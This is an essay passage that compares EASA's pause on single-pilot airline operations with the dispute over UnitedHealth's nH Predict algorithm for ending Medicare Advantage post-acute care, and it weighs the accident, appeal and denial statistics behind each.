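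They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. This finding concerns the burden of proof and does not show that one pilot is more dangerous. EASA accepted it for cockpits of current design, and said it would need new technology and more research before exploring the idea further. It redirected its rule-making towards "smart cockpit" systems, which would first have to be proven with two pilots on duty. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, noted that the agency had signalled this in its safety plan that January. Work on rules that would permit a lone pilot in the cruise has therefore stopped for now.

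The companion *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives the best evidence for the value of a second pilot. It cites US accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airlines, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. Those aircraft were smaller and had much less automation than a modern airliner, so the comparison overstates the danger of a pilot collapsing alone in an A350, which would probably fly on under autopilot until someone woke the other pilot.

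Sudden collapse is very rare. The report cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, which makes the chance in a solo period of two and a half hours about one in nine million. Partial incapacitation and heavy fatigue are far more common. In a survey, European pilots reported noticing one or the other in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once in every 200 periods of two and a half hours. Pilots who had witnessed such an event may have been more willing to answer, and many events were probably just drowsiness. Still, a drowsy pilot is less likely to notice a slow change in fuel or weather, and that is the lapse automation is least able to make up for.

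Here regulation, not the market, kept the more expensive human judgment. An airline applying the adoption rule would count the saved salaries, whereas EASA's test leaves them out. That protects passengers from losses the airline would not pay for, but the test would also reject a system that saved a great deal of money and added a tiny risk, even if society as a whole gained. In this case the test may have sacrificed little economic benefit, since Rutten and colleagues expected none unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

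### Ending care on a prediction

No regulator required such a comparison before American health insurers began to use algorithms to predict when patients could go home. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each older or disabled person they cover. Many members need post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The tool compares a patient with records of about six million others and estimates how long the care will last.

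Estimating this well requires foresight. A therapist who sees a patient every day may notice that he is frightened of the stairs or that his wife can't lift him, and these may be broken-leg cues. But the evidence on bail judges and hiring managers gives reason to doubt how well people use such cues, so the therapist may not predict better than the tool.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care against his doctors' advice, and his family spent about $150,000 on a nursing home before he died the following year. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined employees who let a patient's stay depart from the prediction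 by more than 1 percent. If that is true, staff were formally allowed to override the tool but had a strong reason not to.

UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit and that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan for the help a patient will need, and says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

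The complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90 percent, because patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten. That figure is almost certainly too high for all denials. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and those with the clearest cases are probably the most likely to do so. An appeal can also succeed because a doctor supplies missing paperwork, which does not mean the original prediction was bad.

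National figures have the same weakness. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7 percent of those. So insurers changed about one refusal in ten, and most of the others were never appealed. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of care, and do not show which refusals involved an algorithm.

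The complaint's figures are more useful for estimating how much of the cost of its mistakes the insurer pays. If 0.2 percent of patients appeal and 90 percent of them win, the company reverses about one denial in 550. In the other cases, the patient, the family or another public programme bears any cost of a wrong decision. An insurer in that position would have little financial reason to check whether its predictions were right.

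In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee investigating Medicare Advantage insurers reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The rise alone does not show that the additional refusals were wrong, since some nursing-home stays are longer than patients need.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The case then moved on to the gathering of evidence. The judge did not rule on whether the tool decided anyone's care, or whether it predicted recovery worse than clinicians do.

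In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but that they must consider the individual patient's condition and cannot end care based on the prediction alone. Like EASA, the agency requires human judgment in the decision. But EASA asked for proof before any airline could fly with one pilot awake, whereas the Medicare agency acted after insurers had used such tools for years. Outsiders also can't easily see whether a reviewer weighed the patient's condition or simply approved the predicted date. The main check is still the fast appeal, which a patient or relative normally has to request by noon on the day before coverage ends.
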